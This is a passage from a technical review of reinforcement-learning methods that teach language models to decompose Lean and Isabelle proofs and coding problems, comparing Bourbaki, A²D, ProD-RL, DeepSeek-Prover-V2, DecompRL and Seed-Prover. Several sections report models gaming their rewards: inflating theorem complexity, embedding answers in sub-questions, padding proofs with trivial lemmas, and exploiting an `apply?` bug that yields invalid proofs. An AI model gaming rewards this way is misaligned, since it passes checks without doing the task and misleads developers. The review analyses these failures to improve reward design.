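Dong and colleagues' training method addresses this by also rewarding lemmas that the model proves, but this partial credit needs a safeguard against padding like that in sketch C. Li and colleagues instead score the structure of a sketch. Their model learned both to decompose and to prove, and when they simply combined the rewards for the two tasks, the detailed decomposition score outweighed the pass-or-fail reward for proofs, and proving stopped improving.

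### Why the best split changes during training

Suppose more training raises V from 0.1 to 0.6 for A's hard lemma, and from 0.4 to 0.6 for each of B's lemmas. A's value is now 0.54 and B's is 0.36. A decomposer that learned to prefer B from the old prover's results would now choose the worse sketch.

The same problem occurs in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a "manager" sets subgoals and a "worker" tries to reach them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the worker's behaviour changes as it learns, so it is hard to tell whether a new result is due to the manager's choices or the worker's progress. Old training data can also become misleading. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces HIRO, which corrects this data to match how the current worker would behave.

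A simpler method, hierarchical actor-critic, replaces each intended subgoal in the data with the state the worker reached. The manager then learns as if the worker had carried out its instructions perfectly. This makes sense for a robot, which always reaches some state even if it misses its target. It is less useful for proofs, because a prover that fails on a lemma may not have proved anything that could replace that lemma in the assembly proof.

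Relabelling also does not teach the manager which subgoals are feasible. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) notes that developers can penalise infeasible subgoals, but that the training data then depends on the worker's current ability again. A decomposer faces the same trade-off because it must propose lemmas that its prover can prove.

Freezing one of the models gives the other a stable target but can limit how much it learns. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained one model to write practice theorems in Lean and another to prove them. When they froze the model that wrote the theorems, the prover soon learned to solve the kinds of problem the other model wrote, and further practice became less useful.

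### How models exploit cheap rewards

Bailey and colleagues also found that a reward based on the prover's success rate can stop producing useful problems after long training. For each unsolved theorem, their "conjecturer" wrote a simpler related theorem, and the prover attempted it eight times. The basic reward was 1 − s, where s was the share of attempts that succeeded. A theorem earned nothing if the prover never solved it or if it was among the easiest 30% of the batch. The reward therefore favored problems that were hard but solvable.

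With this reward alone, the model learned to make theorems artificially complicated. Eventually, more than 80% of them had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", and the conclusions became very long. These theorems were difficult enough to earn a reward but did not help the prover solve the original ones. Bailey and colleagues prevented this by multiplying the reward by a second model's score for relevance and clarity.

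The conjecturer wrote practice problems rather than lemmas for a sketch, so it did not need an assembly proof. But a decomposer could exploit a similar reward by proposing unnatural lemmas of the right difficulty.

Liang and colleagues observed a different failure, in which the model stopped proposing useful subproblems and answered the question directly. To prevent this, they had to require at least three subproblems per question. Their reward for splitting depended on whether the final answer was correct, so a model that could reach the answer without splitting gained little reward by splitting well.

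Rewarding only finished Lean proofs makes it harder to inflate the reward with trivial lemmas, but gives no credit for partial progress. Scores for a sketch's structure and grades from a second model can reward an unfinished proof, but neither directly measures whether the prover can complete the proof.

### Bourbaki

*Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the hierarchical approach to Lean. In many problems where this approach is used, the possible subgoals are known in advance, but a prover has to invent its own lemmas, so Bourbaki makes proposing a subgoal one of the agent's actions.

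The current goals form a stack with the theorem at the bottom. When the agent writes a valid `have` statement, the new claim goes on top, and the agent works on it next. Once the agent proves the claim, the system removes it and returns to the goal below. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of

∑ₜ γᵗ × [R(sₜ, g₀) + λ × R(sₜ, gₜ)],

where g₀ is the theorem, gₜ is the goal on top of the stack at step t, and sₜ is the partial proof so far. R is 1 if the agent has solved the goal and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much subgoals count relative to the theorem.

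This gives the agent some feedback before it finishes the proof, but λ is hard to choose. If λ is zero, the reward is as sparse as before. If λ is 0.1 and there is no discounting, the agent gets as much reward for ten trivial subgoals as for the theorem. Without further safeguards, an agent trained on this objective could learn to produce subgoals like those in sketch C.

Zimmer and colleagues combined two existing 7-billion-parameter provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina, and used the idea only to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, not to train a model. The search scores partial proofs by their depth and the number of subgoals they have solved. They write that reinforcement learning could also solve the problem, but report no such experiment. A flawed score can waste time in a search, but it does not change the model's weights.

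Bourbaki solved 26 of 658 PutnamBench problems with a budget of 512. In smaller tests with a single prover, Zimmer and colleagues compared the search with ordinary whole-proof sampling:

| Prover | Budget | Whole proofs | With Bourbaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP | 64 | 6 of 644 | 7 of 644 |
| STP | 128 | 7 of 644 | 8 of 644 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, without written reasoning | 128 | 15 of 658 | 23 of 658 |

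The DeepSeek model had needed 1,024 whole-proof samples to solve 23 problems by itself. However, the search also checks individual steps with Lean, and there is no comparison with a version that lacks the subgoal reward. The gain may come from the search rather than the reward.

Some of the proofs may also be invalid. Zimmer and colleagues required each proof to close the goal and pass Lean's type check, but do not mention checking which axioms it depends on. They also saw their models use `apply?`, the tactic behind the invalid proofs that Bodla and Yang found.

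### Adaptive ability decomposing

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a decomposer for mathematics questions with known final answers, rather than for formal proofs, in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, A²D, starts with two copies of the same model. One learns to split questions into sub-questions, and the other, the "reasoner", learns to answer questions with some help from those sub-questions.

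To score a split, a fixed model attempts the original question several times with the sub-questions in its prompt. The reward is

R = quality × format.

The quality score is 1 if at least one attempt gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the output passes simple checks, such as starting with the tag for a sub-question. Chen and colleagues use GRPO to train the decomposer on this reward.

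Requiring only one correct answer makes rewards more common on hard questions. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, a split with eight attempts earns the reward 57% of the time. But splits that raise the success rate to 50% or 90% both earn it almost every time, so the reward hardly distinguishes between them.

The trained decomposer then writes sub-questions for the whole training set. The reasoner first attempts each question without them. If too few attempts succeed, it tries again with the sub-questions in its prompt and also trains on the correct solutions it writes this way. This training leaves the sub-questions out of the prompt, so the reasoner learns to solve the questions without them.

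Chen and colleagues gave the decomposer's sub-questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as hints and measured how often at least one of its attempts was correct. The average over four benchmarks rose from 34.2% with the untrained decomposer to 38.2% with the trained one. This is the most direct evidence here that reinforcement learning can improve a decomposer, because the model answering the questions stayed the same.

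The reasoner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also improved. Over eight benchmarks, it scored 20.9% before training, 23.4% after ordinary GRPO and 26.5% after A²D. Ordinary GRPO with twice as many attempts gave 23.2%, so the gain did not come from extra sampling of that kind. The same decomposer raised the scores of three other models by only 0.7 to 1.2 points over GRPO.

These results do not show how much of the reasoner's gain came from training the decomposer, because Chen and colleagues do not report a reasoner trained with hints from the untrained decomposer. The comparison with GRPO also leaves out the computation used to train the decomposer.

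The format check was important. When Chen and colleagues removed it and rewarded the average success rate instead of a single success, the decomposer began to write worked solutions rather than sub-questions. One problem was to find how many of 50 students belonged to both of two clubs, given each club's size and the number of students in neither. The altered decomposer calculated the answer, 5, inside its "sub-question". With the original reward, its sub-questions were how to apply set theory and how to set up equations from the given conditions.

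Such hints can help a model choose a method, but they are not lemmas. The trained decomposer usually wrote around two short sub-questions, and in this example neither stated an intermediate result. A Lean decomposer has to state each lemma exactly and prove that the lemmas imply the theorem, so the gains may not carry over to Lean.

Chen et al. also train the decomposer against a fixed model and write all the sub-questions before the reasoner's training starts. The decomposer's training target therefore doesn't change, but the hints cannot adapt as the reasoner improves. Chen et al. suggest that future decomposers should match the style and level of detail of their hints to the reasoner's ability.

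## Rewarding the lemmas a model proves

Dong and colleagues designed ProD-RL (Proof Decomposer), a training method that rewards a model for the lemmas it proves even when it fails to prove the theorem. Their 2024 experiments were an early direct test of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to split formal proofs into lemmas. They also ran reinforcement learning on a version of the model that does not propose lemmas, a comparison many later studies lack.

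### Teaching the model to write lemmas

A single model both proposes lemmas and proves them. It is based on Llemma 7B, an open language model trained on mathematics, and it writes proofs in Isabelle. The model proposes a lemma by writing its statement between two special markers, just before the proof step that uses it. A program extracts each marked statement and gives it back to the model as a new theorem, which the model can prove directly or split into further lemmas, so each attempt produces a proof tree.

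The model learns this format from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. Contributors to the library usually state and prove their helper lemmas before the main theorem. Dong and colleagues moved each of these lemmas to the point where the human proof uses it and put markers around it. They then fine-tuned Llemma on 312,000 examples, so the model also learned to imitate the lemmas people had chosen. Every example starts with another marker that indicates whether the proof will propose lemmas. The developers can set this marker to make the model split a theorem or prove it directly.

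At test time, the model does not see the helper lemmas that the human author wrote for the theorem. It can still use definitions and theorems from the other files that the author built on. Most earlier tests had left the helper lemmas in the prompt, which makes the task easier. Dong and colleagues measured the difference with one fine-tuned model and four attempts per theorem:

| Test conditions | Theorems proved |
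|---|---|
| Helper lemmas in the prompt, theorems split at random between training and test | 45.7% |
| Helper lemmas in the prompt, no training proof refers to a test theorem | 39.7% |
| No helper lemmas, no training proof refers to a test theorem | 35.7% |

Taking away the human lemmas lowered this model's score by 4 points, even though it had not needed to prove them. This is a rough estimate of how much a decomposer could gain by proposing the same lemmas as people. The gain could be larger with more attempts, or if the model found lemmas that suited it better.

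### One round of training

Reinforcement learning starts after one pass of fine-tuning and lasts 20 rounds. Each round uses 5,000 theorems from the training library and works as follows:

1. The model writes a direct proof of every theorem. For at least half of the theorems, it also writes a sketch. The system ranks the theorems by how likely the model is to propose lemmas for them, forces a sketch for the top half, and lets the model's own probabilities decide for the rest.
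2. The model does the same for the lemmas in these sketches, and for the lemmas in the human proofs. At the third level below the theorem, it may write only direct proofs.
3. Isabelle checks each assembly proof with the lemmas assumed, and two filters remove useless lemmas.
4. The system determines which proofs are globally correct and gives them a reward of 1. All others get 0.
5. The model trains on the proofs that passed Isabelle's check, each with its own weight, and on the human proofs of the same theorems.

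Forcing sketches in step 1 matters because a model that rarely proposes lemmas would get little training signal about which ones work. Direct proofs are often easier to get right, so without this rule training could push the model towards never splitting proofs into lemmas.

The first filter discards a sketch if one of its lemmas directly implies the theorem. It would reject sketch C from the previous section, which restates its theorem. The second filter deletes any lemma that the assembly proof does not need, so it would remove 0 = 0 from an otherwise sound sketch. How well the first filter catches disguised restatements is less clear, because the only example Dong and colleagues give is a lemma identical to the theorem.

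### The weight of a sketch

Suppose a sketch proposes lemmas l₁, …, lₖ. If Isabelle accepts its assembly proof, the sketch gets the weight

w = γʰ × V(l₁) × V(l₂) × … × V(lₖ),

and otherwise its weight is 0. Here h is the length of the assembly proof together with the lemma statements, and γ = exp(−0.0005) is a discount factor that favours short proofs. V(lᵢ) is a prediction, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the current model can prove lemma lᵢ. A second copy of Llemma makes this prediction from the lemma's statement, and learns to do so from the rewards in step 4. For a direct proof there are no lemmas, so the weight is simply γʰ.

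Apart from the length discount, this weight is the value of a decomposition as defined in the previous section, with predictions in place of measured success rates. For example, a sketch of length 200 might prove that 6 divides n³ − n from the lemmas that 2 and 3 divide it. If V is 0.9 for the first lemma and 0.8 for the second, the weight is 0.905 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65, where 0.905 is the length discount. If the sketch uses the false lemma that 4 divides n³ − n, and V for that lemma is 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.07. A direct proof of the same length would have a weight of about 0.9.

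Extra lemmas can never raise the weight, because every V is at most 1. This avoids the problem with rewarding a model for each lemma it proves. But a direct proof therefore usually gets a higher weight than a sketch of the same length, which is another reason to force the model to keep trying sketches.

Expert iteration would instead give a sketch a weight of 1 if the model proved all its lemmas and 0 otherwise. ProD-RL uses a prediction, so it can learn from a good sketch even when the model fails to prove a lemma that it can usually prove. But a false lemma that looks plausible also gets some credit. The problem of blame from the previous section also affects the prediction.

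Dong and colleagues point out that ProD-RL is otherwise similar to expert iteration. The weights are never negative, so failed proofs are left out of the training data and the model does not learn from them directly.

### Results on new theorems

Dong and colleagues tested four models and gave each one 16 attempts per theorem. The main test has about 4,300 theorems from 36 entries of the Archive that no other entry depends on. A second test has about 2,000 theorems from files submitted after April 2023, the cutoff for Llemma's training data.

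| Model | Main test | Files after April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without lemmas | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without lemmas | 42.4% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuning with lemmas | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| ProD-RL | 45.5% | 39.5% |

Fine-tuning the model to imitate human lemmas lowered its score by 2.6 points on the main test and 2.9 points on the newer files, compared with fine-tuning without lemmas. Dong and colleagues suggest that proposing correct lemmas is hard in itself and distracts the model from learning to write direct proofs.

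Reinforcement learning then raised the score of the model with lemmas by 4.7 points on the main test. More than half of this gain made up for the earlier loss, and the rest put ProD-RL 2.1 points (about 90 theorems) ahead of the best model without lemmas. On the newer files, reinforcement learning added 3.0 points, which almost exactly offset the loss from imitation and left ProD-RL ahead by 0.1 points (about two theorems).

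The 4.7-point gain measures how much training improved a model that already proposed lemmas. But for someone who wants to prove as many theorems as possible, the relevant gain is 2.1 points on one test and almost none on the other.

Even the 2.1 points may overstate the benefit. An attempt with lemmas is a whole proof tree, which can take several calls to the model, and a lemma proved in one tree can complete another. ProD-RL therefore had more computation per theorem than the models without lemmas. Those models were also trained on human proofs with the helper lemmas in the prompt, but tested without them. However, the model fine-tuned with lemmas had the same advantages as ProD-RL and still scored lowest, so extra computation at test time cannot explain ProD-RL's gain over that model.

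Chance could also account for some of the difference. The theorems in the main test come from only 36 entries, and theorems from the same entry tend to resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than 4,300. The model also did worse after 15 rounds of training than after 10, which Dong and colleagues attribute to possible instability. But every version of ProD-RL that they tested beat fine-tuning with lemmas, so that improvement does not depend on choosing a favorable stopping point.

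All four models scored lower on the newer files. ProD-RL's score fell the most, by 6.0 points, compared with 4.0 to 4.7 for the others. Dong and colleagues conclude that their method is less robust when the test theorems differ from the training theorems. Another possible explanation is that Llemma's original training data included some of the main test's files. A model that proposes lemmas could then recall some of the human-written ones, which it couldn't do for files written later.

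Results on miniF2F fit the first explanation better, because its competition problems look nothing like the Archive. With 64 attempts per problem, ProD-RL solved 39.3% of the test half, the same as fine-tuning with lemmas and slightly below the 40.6% for fine-tuning without them. On the validation half, it solved 41.4%, compared with 44.7% for fine-tuning with lemmas and 46.3% without them. ProD-RL also failed to propose meaningful lemmas for these problems.

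Lemmas were probably not the main cause of the drop on the validation half, since reinforcement learning without lemmas scored even lower there, at 40.6%. Training on the Archive may have specialised both models and made them worse at competition problems. Dong and colleagues add that school-level problems may not need to be split into lemmas.

Most of ProD-RL's gain on the main test came from theorems whose human proofs have a lemma tree at most two levels deep. All the models did badly on theorems with deeper trees, and ProD-RL did not do significantly better than the others. Splitting proofs into lemmas should help most on these deeper theorems, but they also provide the least training signal.

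### Better splitting or more training data

During training, the model proposed and proved lemmas that were not in the Archive. They made up 37.7% of the replay buffer, the store of recent examples that the model trains on. Dong and colleagues credit these lemmas for the improvement. The lemmas may have helped the model learn to choose better lemmas, or they may have made it a better prover by giving it more theorems to practise on.

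The way ProD-RL assigns credit favours the second explanation. If the model proposes and proves a lemma but Isabelle rejects the assembly proof, the sketch gets a weight of 0. The model then trains only on proving the lemma, whose statement is already in the prompt. It therefore learns to prove lemmas from this partial credit, but it learns to propose them only from sketches whose assembly proofs check.

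Dong and colleagues give an example from graph theory in which the model had to prove that the shortest path from a vertex to itself has length 0. The model proposed the lemma that the shortest path between two vertices is no longer than any other path between them. It proved the lemma but made mistakes in proving the theorem, so the lemma became extra training material.

Another new lemma states that a set is at least as large as any of its subsets, a fact the Archive already contained in a different Isabelle format. Dong and colleagues describe such lemmas as data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing examples to the training data. If rewordings like this count towards the 37.7%, the share of mathematically new lemmas is lower.

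In a third example, the model really did split the theorem, which gives the size of a set after adding an element x. The size stays the same if x was already in the set and goes up by one otherwise. The model proposed one lemma for each case, and the assembly proof combined them in a single line. The split is sensible but obvious, because the theorem's statement already names the two cases.

These examples do not show how common each kind of lemma is. Dong and colleagues picked them by hand, mostly from easier theorems, because much of the Archive is too specialised to judge quickly. They note that the model's lemmas typically involve no complex ideas. They attribute this partly to the small model and dataset and partly to the Archive, where many human-written lemmas also state basic facts.

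The model trained by reinforcement learning without lemmas did not improve, which is some indirect evidence for the practice explanation. It trained on theorems whose human proofs it had already studied, while ProD-RL started from the same theorems but generated new ones during training. A shortage of new theorems could explain the difference even if ProD-RL did not get better at splitting proofs into lemmas.

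Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. One would add ProD-RL's proved lemmas to the training data of a model that writes only direct proofs. If that model improved as much, the lemmas helped by serving as extra training examples. The other would keep the prover fixed and compare lemmas proposed before and after reinforcement learning, as Chen and colleagues did with sub-questions. Dong and colleagues report neither experiment, so their results establish that training with lemmas helped this model, but not that it learned to decompose proofs better.

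### Hierarchical training in Lean

*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* makes stronger claims for the same general approach. Fabian Glöckle, a doctoral researcher at Meta, lists the study in his *Curriculum Vitae* as joint work with A. Gu, Gabriel Synnaeve and Amaury Hayat for a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning.

According to its abstract, reinforcement learning can train a model to decompose proofs. The abstract also reports that lemmas help training get past plateaus where whole-proof training stops improving, because a model that proposes lemmas explores a wider range of proofs and the lemmas provide new training data. A 7-billion-parameter model reportedly achieved strong results and needed fewer samples than whole-proof generation.

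The claim about plateaus is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning helped only the model that proposed lemmas. But better scores after training on the new data could again come from a better prover rather than better decomposition. To show that the model learned to decompose, the study would need a comparison with a fixed prover or something equivalent.

The abstract does not describe the reward or the controls and contains no scores. An abstract for a talk at MIT CSAIL, *Improving and Proving*, repeats the main claims, also without scores for this work. The MATH-AI Workshop (2025) does not count as formal publication and asked for four-page papers, which left authors little room for detailed experiments.

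The July 2026 survey *From Solvers to Research* argues that developers must report the reward, the way the model interacts with the proof assistant, and the compute budget before anyone can attribute a gain to reinforcement learning. By this standard, the abstract alone is weak evidence, though it is a reason to take the approach seriously. ProD-RL's results are smaller and more mixed, but they deserve more weight because readers can check how they were obtained.

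### A related test on programs

Glöckle and Synnaeve later worked on *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026), a similar method for writing computer programs. It trains one copy of a model to split a programming problem into functions and another copy to write the functions. This tests the decomposer more directly than ProD-RL does, though it is not a replication of the Lean study.

The decomposer describes each function in words and specifies its inputs and outputs. The second model, the implementer, then writes several versions of each function without seeing the code for the others. With six functions and eight versions of each, the system makes 49 model calls, and the versions can be combined into 8⁶ = 262,144 possible programs. Running a program on test cases takes far less computation than generating one, so the system can try many of these combinations.

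Decugis and colleagues trained the decomposer for 30,000 steps with the implementer frozen, then the implementer for 30,000 steps with the decomposer frozen. For each problem, the decomposer proposed eight splits, and the system tested up to 512 random combinations for each.

The system scores all the results for a problem with the function

score(r₁, …, rₙ) = β × ln(average of exp(rᵢ/β)),

where rᵢ is 1 if program i passes every test and 0 otherwise. With a very large β the score is the share of programs that pass, and with a β close to zero it is 1 as soon as any program passes. Values in between reward the first few successes most. At β = 0.3, for example, raising the share that pass from 0% to 10% adds 0.39 to the score, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.05.

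A split's credit is the score for all eight splits minus the score without that split. Suppose 10% of the programs from one split pass and none from the other seven do. At β = 0.3, the successful split gets a credit of about +0.09, and each of the others gets about −0.01. Unlike the weights in ProD-RL, these credits can be negative, so training also discourages splits that did worse than the rest.

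Decugis and colleagues compared methods by the amount of text the models generated, which is fairer than counting attempts when one method makes many short calls. The following table shows the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, using Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Tokens per problem | Untrained model | GRPO | Training for pass@8 | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
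| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 15% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 16% | 29% | 27% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 46% | 48% |

The first three columns of results are for whole programs. DecompRL did much worse than GRPO at 5,000 and 10,000 tokens but overtook it at 50,000. Training for pass@8 rewards a group of eight attempts if any of them succeeds. At the largest budget, DecompRL beat this method by 2 percentage points, or about 6 of the 279 problems. The token counts leave out the computation needed to run the extra programs. Decugis and colleagues therefore recommend DecompRL for finding solutions to hard problems rather than as a replacement for ordinary reinforcement learning.

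They also report that training the decomposer raised the success rate per split. The implementer was frozen during that stage, so the improvement cannot have come from a better implementer. Together with Chen and colleagues' results on sub-questions, this suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how a model splits problems, at least outside formal proofs.

However, the decomposer also learned to propose fewer functions as training went on. In another of their comparisons, models that did equally well with 10 splits per problem had very different results with 100, and those that proposed more functions gained more from the extra splits. Training that rewards success with few splits may therefore teach a model to propose too few functions to do well with many.

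Recombining parts would not have the same advantage in Lean. The tests for a programming problem apply only to the complete program, so the system has to search for a combination of functions that works. Lean checks each lemma's proof separately, so with eight attempts at each of six lemmas, it has to check only 48 lemma proofs and the assembly proof. Prompted decomposers already benefit from this separate checking.

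## Training on finished proofs

ProD-RL weights each sketch by the predicted chance of proving its lemmas. A simpler approach, which DeepSeek took with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025, is to reward only the finished proof and hope that better lemmas follow. Ren and colleagues call the work "Reinforcement Learning for Subgoal Decomposition" in their title, but the first decompositions came from prompting, and the main reward does not depend on the decomposition.

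### How DeepSeek made the first examples

The project began with a prompted pipeline. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, analyses a theorem in ordinary language and then writes a Lean sketch. A prover with 7 billion parameters works on the sketch's lemmas one at a time and can use earlier lemmas as assumptions. Once it has proved every lemma, the pipeline joins the proofs into a complete proof.

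Ren and colleagues selected problems that the 7B prover could not solve directly, even though it had proved all their lemmas. Each problem became one training example, containing DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning and plan followed by the complete Lean proof. This produced only hundreds of examples. The Kimina-Prover team, which developed a rival model in the same period, instead started with complete formal proofs and had general-purpose models write reasoning that could have led to them.

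DeepSeek then fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on these examples and on Lean proofs from expert iteration that had no written reasoning. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter version on the large model's outputs and applied the same reinforcement learning.

The finished model writes its plan and the whole proof in one output, so it does whole-proof generation rather than lemma-based proving.

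### What the reward can teach about lemmas

The main reward is an ordinary outcome reward. It can still affect how the model plans, because standard GRPO applies the same score to every token of an output, including the plan.

Suppose half of the 32 outputs for a theorem use a good plan that succeeds 30% of the time, and half use a poor plan that succeeds 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2, so each success scores +2 and each failure −0.5. The good plan then scores +0.25 on average and the poor plan −0.25. Training therefore favours the good plan overall, even though 70% of the outputs that use it fail, and each failure makes the plan less likely.

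This only works if the proof follows the plan. Otherwise, both plans succeed equally often and neither gains an advantage. For example, the model might plan to prove that 2 and 3 divide n³ − n, but then check all six remainders modulo 6. Lean would accept the proof, and training would reinforce a plan that the proof didn't use.

Ren and colleagues found that the structure of the proofs often differed from the plan, so early in training they added a consistency reward that penalises a proof for leaving out any of the planned `have` lemmas. They write that this improved accuracy, especially on complex multi-step theorems, but they don't compare scores with and without the reward.

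The consistency reward makes the main reward more informative about plans, but it measures whether the proof contains the planned lemmas, not whether those lemmas are good. A plan whose only lemma restates the theorem would also satisfy the consistency reward.

A proof may also contain lemmas it doesn't need, so a large number of `have` statements is not evidence of good decomposition. In the Lean forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), Floris van Doorn quoted a passage from one of the model's proofs that establishes p = 2 three times under different names and repeats bounds on two other numbers. Van Doorn joked that the model had "certainly learned how to break proofs into small steps", but also found the proofs impressive, because some earlier models had done little more than pass a couple of useful facts to an automated tactic.

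### Results and missing comparisons

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can also write Lean directly, without the written reasoning and plan. The 671B model scored as follows in the two modes:

| Attempts per problem | miniF2F test, with reasoning | miniF2F test, without | PutnamBench, with reasoning | PutnamBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 59.5% | – | – |
| 32 | 82.4% | 73.8% | 22 of 658 | 9 of 658 |
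| 1,024 | 86.6% | 76.7% | 49 of 658 | 16 of 658 |
| 8,192 | 88.9% | 78.3% | – | – |

These were the best published results for a prover at the time. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, later checked all 49 Putnam proofs and found them valid, but two of the formal statements contained errors that made the problems much easier. After DeepSeek received the corrected statements, the total was 47 of 657. The 7B model's PutnamBench totals are less reliable because some of its proofs relied on the `apply?` bug described earlier.

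The model does much better with reasoning, and the extra text does not fully explain this. On miniF2F, an output with reasoning is about nine times as long as one without. Yet 32 outputs with reasoning achieve a higher score than 1,024 without, using about 216,000 tokens in total rather than 780,000. DeepSeek also trained only the reasoning mode with the sketch-based examples and reinforcement learning, so the gap combines the effects of written reasoning, those examples and reinforcement learning.

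Ren and colleagues do not report an ablation (a test with one part removed) that isolates the effect of decomposition. Useful comparisons would be the model's score before reinforcement learning, or its score after the same training on examples without planned lemmas. In the forum thread, Ayush Agrawal asked how much reinforcement learning had added to the first fine-tuning. Huajian Xin, a co-author who had left before colleagues finished the project, did not know the details.

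The closest available comparison uses the validation half of miniF2F. During training, the pipeline of DeepSeek-V3 and the 7B prover solved 220 of the 244 problems (90.2%). Ren and colleagues then gave the trained 671B model 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24, and it solved 2.

This is weak evidence that training added little to prompted decomposition, because the comparison is not fair to either side. The 7B prover had trained on lemmas from these same problems, so 90.2% is not a normal test score. The 24 remaining problems were the hardest for the pipeline, and Ren and colleagues do not report how many of the 220 the trained model could solve alone. The result does show that prompted sketches were already good enough to solve most problems of this kind.

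Other systems have since passed these scores by a wide margin. ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached 99.6% on the miniF2F test problems and solved 331 of 657 PutnamBench problems in July 2025. Logical Intelligence's Aleph had solved 668 of 672 PutnamBench problems by January 6, 2026, and finished the set in August. But Aleph does much more work on each problem than a model that samples whole proofs. Logical Intelligence reports an average of 2,538 calls to Lean per problem for the completed set. Aleph's higher scores therefore do not show that Logical Intelligence found a better training reward.

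### Seed-Prover's formatting penalty

*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also uses an outcome reward, and adds a formatting penalty to encourage the model to write lemmas before the main theorem. Each lemma is a separate Lean declaration, like the theorems that Hilbert extracts from a sketch, rather than a `have` statement inside a long proof. The system can therefore save proved lemmas and use them in later attempts.

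DeepSeek's consistency reward checks whether the proof keeps the planned lemmas, while ByteDance's penalty depends only on where the lemmas appear. A model could avoid the penalty by putting a trivial lemma in the right place. ByteDance's paper illustrates the format with a proof that 1 + 2 = 3 from the lemmas 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. Only the reward for finishing the proof could encourage the model to choose useful lemmas.

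ByteDance's training also gives the model practice in using lemmas. The prompts randomly include proved lemmas, failed lemmas, earlier attempts, hints in ordinary language and Lean's error messages. The model earns the reward if it turns this material into a finished proof. This practice could help with the problem found in *Ineq-Comp*, where models did poorly even when the prompt contained a proof of one of the parts. However, it trains the model to write assembly proofs more than to propose lemmas.

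A separate "proposer" module suggests 10 to 50 possible facts about a problem at a time, without committing to a plan. For a problem about an unknown function, it might suggest that the function is injective or periodic. In the setting that uses the most compute, the system starts with about 5,000 conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one. It runs for days, builds a pool of several thousand proved facts, and gives the model the few hundred highest-ranked ones for the final proof.

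Seed-Prover ranks lemmas higher when the model rarely managed to prove them, because these were often crucial to the final proof. Quarry instead ranks decompositions higher when their hardest lemma looks easy. The two rules are compatible because Quarry ranks before it tries to prove the lemmas, when it might still fail to prove a hard one, while Seed-Prover ranks lemmas it has already proved.

Two of the system's lower-compute settings give some idea of what working on lemmas adds. In the light setting, the model repairs whole proof attempts 8 to 16 times using Lean's messages, and the system solved 201 PutnamBench problems. In the medium setting, the model also works separately on lemmas it failed to prove, and the total rose to 331. However, the medium setting also uses more computation, and *Seed-Prover* does not compare the two settings with equal computation.

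Repair alone made a large difference on at least one problem. The light setting, which takes about as much compute as generating 64 to 256 whole proofs, proved a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad that had taken a budget of 8,192 attempts without repair.

There is also no ablation of the formatting penalty. A model trained without the penalty might have written fewer lemmas but proved just as many theorems. ByteDance's later system, Seed-Prover 1.5, has a separate model for decomposition, trained with its own reward.

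### Lemmas as training problems

Models rarely earn an outcome reward on hard theorems, so developers also train them on the lemmas from those theorems as separate problems. If a model proves a lemma in 20% of attempts, a group of 32 attempts contains at least one success more than 99.9% of the time. If a theorem requires five such lemmas and the model's success on each is independent, a group of 32 attempts at the whole theorem usually contains no successful proof.

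Ren and colleagues make two training problems from a lemma, one that assumes the earlier lemmas in the sketch and one that does not. Suppose a sketch for n³ − n first factorises the expression and then proves that 3 divides it. The second lemma would produce these problems:

```lean
-- with the earlier lemma as an assumption
theorem three_dvd_a (n : ℤ)
    (h1 : n ^ 3 - n = (n - 1) * n * (n + 1)) :
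    3 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry

-- without the earlier lemma
theorem three_dvd_b (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n ^ 3 - n := by sorry
```

The first version is easier because it includes the factorisation. A prover can follow a curriculum, starting with problems like this and working up to the full theorem. Ren and colleagues compare this curriculum to how AlphaProof trains on variations of a problem it is trying to solve.

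Ren and colleagues at DeepSeek used these lemmas in expert iteration for the mode without reasoning, but do not report using them in the later reinforcement learning. They took the lemmas from the validation half of miniF2F, which has the same mix of subjects as the test half. The curriculum may therefore have helped more on miniF2F than it would on other kinds of mathematics.

Better scores after this kind of training are weak evidence of better decomposition, as with the new lemmas in ProD-RL. DeepSeek-V3 writes the statements, and the prover learns only how to prove them.

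This arrangement avoids the problem that Bailey and colleagues had with their conjecturer, which learned to write artificially complicated theorems. In this pipeline, DeepSeek-V3 receives no reward for its lemmas, so it cannot learn to exploit one.

ByteDance applies a similar idea in reinforcement learning. If a problem is too hard for the model to prove in a single output, the proposer writes easier variants for the training set. ByteDance also leaves out problems the model already proves more than a quarter of the time.

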